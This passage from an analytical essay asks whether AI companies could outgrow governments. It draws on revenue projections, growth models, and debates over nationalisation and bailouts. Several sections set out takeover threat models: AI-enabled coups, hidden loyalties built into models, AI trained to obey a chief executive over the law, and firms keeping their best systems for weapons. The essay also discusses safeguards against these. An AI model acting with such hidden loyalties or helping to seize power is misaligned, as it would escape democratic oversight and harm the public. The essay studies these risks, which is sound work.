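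jhallard argues that money can't simply replace such people, since Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up. But xAI's early success suggests that a determined owner can sometimes build a leading team quickly.

Part of this scenario was mildly tested in 2026, when Anthropic had a public fight with the president and the government threatened to take control of its product. Investors did not pull out, as Anthropic's share sale in November showed. A seizure would frighten them far more than a threat, but they evidently tolerate more political risk than the scenario assumes.

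History also supports the argument less than it first appears to. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, the canal's former owners expected traffic to stop without their foreign pilots. Most of those pilots walked out that September, but Egypt kept the ships moving with its own pilots and hastily recruited replacements. A government could not count on the same result with an AI developer, because training AI models changes much more from year to year than steering ships through a canal.

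jhallard accepts that a government with enough at stake can rewrite the law, and it may not need to seize anything. It could send chips and electricity to a more cooperative competitor. Moving new chips would take months or years, but another developer could start using an existing data centre within weeks. Hegseth did not even need to do that, because OpenAI was ready to sign.

How much a state needs the developer's staff depends on what it wants. If it wants the best model two years from now, it needs willing researchers, who are hard to recruit by force. If it wants to use a model that already exists, it needs the model's files, enough chips to run them and some competent engineers. If it only wants the developer to stop, it can cut off power to the data centres without understanding the software they run.

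## Projections of how far AI firms could grow relative to states

In 2026 the American government could still take a leading developer's models off the market by sending a letter. No AI firm has outgrown a large state, so past events can't settle whether one ever could, and only forecasts bear directly on that question. Forecasts are weaker evidence than records of past events because they rest on assumptions that nobody can check yet, so it matters how much their conclusions change when those assumptions change.

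### When a firm's revenue would match a government's

Suppose a firm has annual revenue $R$, growing at rate $g$, and a government has annual receipts $T$, growing at rate $h$. The two are equal after

$$t = \frac{\ln(T/R)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)}$$

years. If $R$ is \$100 billion, $T$ is \$5 trillion and $h$ is 4%, a firm that triples its revenue every year catches up in about 3.7 years. A firm that grows by 50% a year needs about 10.7.

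The real figures are close to these. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about \$81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate is a forecast, since companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). US federal receipts rose 3% to a record \$5.40 trillion in the year to September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The table starts from these figures and keeps $h$ at 3%.

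| Assumed growth of Anthropic's revenue | Multiple per year | Years to match federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of the second quarter of 2026 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Pace of the third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Tripling every year | 3 | 3.9 |
| Pace of the run rate from July to October 2026 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 50% a year | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| 20% a year | 1.2 | 27.5 |

The July figure used for the 2.3 comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Three of these growth rates are for the same company within seven months, but the projected date ranges from early 2028 to early 2032 depending on which one is used.

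None of these rates is likely to last. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply. A small firm can multiply its sales by winning part of what businesses already spend on software, but to reach trillions in revenue it has to take a large share of all spending in the economy. If Anthropic's growth rate were 200% in the first year and then halved every year, to 100%, then 50%, and so on, its revenue would level off at around \$1.2 trillion. That is well above any company's revenue today, but less than a quarter of current federal receipts.

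The growth rate of federal receipts would change too. It was only 3% last year, partly because a Supreme Court ruling forced the Treasury to refund \$145 billion of tariffs. More importantly, investors' bets on AI pay off only if AI firms find trillions more in revenue, which would imply much faster growth in the leading economies, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). If federal receipts grew by 20% a year as a result, a firm growing by 50% a year would need almost 19 years to catch up instead of 11. But that depends on Congress adjusting the tax system, because about four-fifths of federal receipts come from taxes on individuals' income and on payrolls, which would bring in less if AI replaced many workers.

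A firm whose revenue matched a government's receipts would also have less to spend as it chose, because it owes most of its revenue to suppliers and staff. Nolan puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 15% in the third quarter, which leaves about \$12 billion a year at the October run rate. Projecting from that figure instead of from revenue delays the date when the firm would match the government's receipts by a little under two years if revenue triples every year, and by about five years if it grows by 50% a year. The government spent \$7.40 trillion last year, \$2 trillion more than it collected.

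The claim that AI firms can outgrow states is much more plausible for a small customer country than for the United States. Anthropic's revenue would overtake the receipts of a government with a tenth of Washington's in 1.8 years if it tripled every year, or in about five if it grew by 50% a year. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects countries without their own frontier developer to bear the risks of advanced AI and get few of the benefits. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that firms could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute over taxes or content rules.

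### If AI speeds up AI research

Ajeya Cotra's four-step scenario for Planned Obsolescence depends on how much more capable the leading company's AI is than everyone else's. It doesn't require the company's revenue to match anyone else's.

1. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, so defenders need AI as well. Software developers already use it to find and patch flaws, and auditors and police may soon need it to catch fraud or stop drones.
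2. AI takes over AI research and greatly speeds it up.
3. The company that is a few months ahead at that point pulls far ahead in ability. Its competitors' systems can no longer protect anyone against its own.
4. The police and armed forces come to depend entirely on that company.

The company could then train its AI to obey the chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command. It could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

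The second and third steps are the doubtful ones. If the leader is three months ahead and research continues at today's pace, the lead amounts to three months of progress. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A competitor that reaches the same point three months later will speed up too, but by then the leader may have a system that nobody else can resist. If research only doubles in speed, the lead amounts to six months of progress at today's pace, and the scenario looks much like the present.

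Keeping several companies at the same level would prevent this, but Cotra sees two problems with it. It would be hard to engineer, and a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. Cotra proposes two safeguards instead:

- Companies must sell any model that they use internally.
- Companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

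The first safeguard would end exclusive access, the main source of danger in the scenario. But it would require a company to sell a model that is very good at hacking, which Anthropic at first chose not to do with Mythos. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as such abilities spread, a smaller group can cause serious political disruption. A law could limit sales to governments and vetted buyers, which would keep some of the benefit. It would also have to control prices, since a company could comply on paper by charging a billion dollars an hour.

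Cotra notes that a third party would have to verify both safeguards. Before research sped up, that body would need to have the staff and inspection rights that most AI overseers lacked in 2026.

### How much depends on the speed-up

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AI becomes permanent. The model covers two competing economies rather than a firm and a state, but it tests the same mechanism. One economy gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the model then tracks the gaps between the two in AI quality, how widely AI is used and the amount of hardware.

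The follower caught up in about a fifth of 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead lasted but was usually modest.

These shares depend on the assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important number in the model is the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks on its own. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, where a value above zero means that better AI speeds up its own improvement. About five-eighths of the simulations therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead. Roughly 78% of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The results should therefore worry readers who believe AI can speed up its own improvement, but readers who doubt this should expect the follower to stay in the contest.

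Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower starts to resist once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest package of measures, which limited the leader's chips, research and investment, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where the lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of cases where it was. A government has a better chance of restraining a firm on its own territory than one country has of restraining another, because it can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. Even so, the result is a reason not to wait until a firm's lead is obvious.

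### Could one company outgrow the whole world?

The most extreme forecast comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author, at a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes as speculative. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. But if AI can do most work, an economy can turn its output into more AI labour, which produces more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is

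$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size and $k$ sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, with $k = 0.001$. They grow by 6% and 4% in the first year. After ten years they stand at 150 and 67, and after fifteen at 600 and 100, so the larger economy's share has risen from 60% to 86%.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the others on its own. Forethought gives more weight to the objection that followers can copy what the leader invents. It concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

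Forethought considers the same feat by a single company "plausible" but "unlikely". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's compute. That would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need factories, machines and robots. The world has about \$400 trillion of physical capital. If the company acquired \$1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month:

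$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}$$

Forethought itself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that pace, the company would have \$1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of the world's total, and would need nearly nine years to reach \$400 trillion. According to a later note on the essay, faster doubling is more plausible because AI would by then have improved itself well beyond human level. The scenario still requires that a government not intervene effectively while a company builds an industrial base larger than the country's own. Forethought lists non-intervention among its conditions, and this condition may be the hardest to satisfy.

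A small group could seize a state with far less. Coups have usually needed willing soldiers and officials, but advanced AI could do their work instead. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about AI workforces that answer only to one leader, hidden loyalties that developers build into a system, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. In an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to...*, Davidson describes three routes. A group could turn the existing armed forces against the state, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

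Of the three cases, only the private force clearly involves a firm outgrowing the state. In the other two, people already in public office might use a firm's technology to escape the control of the courts and the legislature, which is closer to the merger that Carvalho and Bremmer fear. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties and advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Department of War could drop Anthropic in 2026 because it had another independent supplier.

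### Objections to the fast scenarios

A company that threatened the government could lose its electricity, chip supply and legal title to its data centres within days, because states control all three. Forethought argues in reply that the company would spend the critical months lobbying, fighting in court and making the government rely on its services. Such delays worked well for AT&T and the early railways. But the American government quickly took control of essential industries in both world wars, and it would probably respond similarly to a firm building its own weapons.

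Another objection is that competitors stay close. In 2026, models that anyone could download were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Cotra replies that a four-month gap could mean a much larger difference in ability once research speeds up. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would also slow down once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the details and no human spy could join the work. But a company has to sell its models to pay for its compute, and competitors can train their own models on the answers. A firm that stopped selling to protect its secrets would need investors willing to wait a long time for returns.

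States can also buy or build the same systems. According to Segal, the United States spent only \$3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded \$109 billion in 2024. Washington could afford to close much of that gap, but assembling a comparable team would take years, so for now it would have to buy the systems. Segal thinks the United States has no stable balance of power between firms and the state, whereas in China the Communist Party is plainly in command. A Chinese developer would therefore find it much harder to pull ahead of its government, however quickly its models improved.

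Physical limits slow everything except software. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Electricity is also a limit. At \$50 million a year per megawatt, the peak rate Dylan Patel mentioned, a firm would need 108,000 megawatts to earn as much as the federal government collects. That is about the average power all the world's data centres would use in 2030, according to the forecast Singh and Reuel cite. Better algorithms can make existing chips do more, so these limits don't rule out Cotra's scenario, which depends more on a sudden gain in ability than on new buildings. They are a much bigger obstacle to a company that wants to dominate the physical economy, because it would need years of construction that others could see.

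### If the investment fails

AI firms could also end up much weaker than states. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached \$900.9 billion by November, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Sacra puts the payments due in the year to September 2027 at \$69.8 billion. Payments then average roughly \$115 billion a year until the end of 2030, well above the company's current revenue run rate of \$81 billion. Anthropic's cash and the money from its share sale could cover the shortfall for a few years if revenue stopped growing, but a sharp fall in revenue would use them up much sooner.

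Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in their summer 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, that the two companies' business may never be profitable. They say a new model loses its value within months, the best models perform much alike, and competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centres would run like a public water or electricity utility, with rules on what they could charge.

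They don't want to rescue the people who lost money, so executives and investors would get no generous payouts. Researchers would move to civil-service pay or leave. jhallard's warning about a forced takeover applies too, since the government would be buying teams whose members could quit. But after a crash, other developers would make fewer lavish offers, so a public salary would look better than it does now.

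Schneier and Sanders's plan has an internal tension. They call OpenAI and Anthropic "too valuable to let die", but if competitors' models are nearly as good and free, customers could switch to them, and the public would lose little when either company closed. Their argument that public ownership would make AI more open and answerable to voters is better, but it supports funding a public laboratory whether or not the companies fail.

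Many readers of Schneier's blog disliked the idea. Some expected other firms to buy the pieces and saw no reason for taxpayers to pay when the government was already running a \$1.9 trillion deficit. Others did not trust the current administration, or any government, with direct control of such powerful systems. One replied that other countries run public enterprises well and might buy the remains if the United States did not.

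Investors have so far been more optimistic. Anthropic's stock closed 17% above the offer price on its first day in November, even as American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That shows investors' confidence at one moment, but it is little guide to whether they will still be confident when the largest bills arrive. An observer quoted by CBS News attributed the volatile trading partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits.

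Whether an AI firm is too important to fail depends on what would stop if it did. A bank's collapse can spread within hours because other banks and depositors panic. A bankrupt AI developer would still have its models, and a court could let it keep serving customers while it renegotiated its debts, much as court-appointed receivers kept most trains running after the railway failures of 1893. The greater danger is to its suppliers. A cloud company that had borrowed to build data centres for the failed developer might struggle to repay its lenders, and several cloud companies could get into trouble at once.

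The government could also rescue an AI developer because of its military importance. In 1971 Congress guaranteed up to \$250 million of loans to Lockheed, a large defence contractor, and the Senate approved the guarantee by one vote. Lockheed survived and repaid the loans. The United States could afford a similar rescue for an AI developer, since Anthropic's compute bill for the coming year is about 3.5% of last year's federal deficit. But Congress might well object, because the government has more than \$40 trillion of debt and spends \$1.36 trillion a year servicing it.

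A rescue would give the government some formal control over the firm, but also a financial reason to be lenient. A treasury that owned a large stake in a developer would lose money whenever a regulator delayed one of the developer's models. If lenders expected the government to step in again, they would lend to the largest developers at lower interest rates than to small ones, and the next failure would be bigger.
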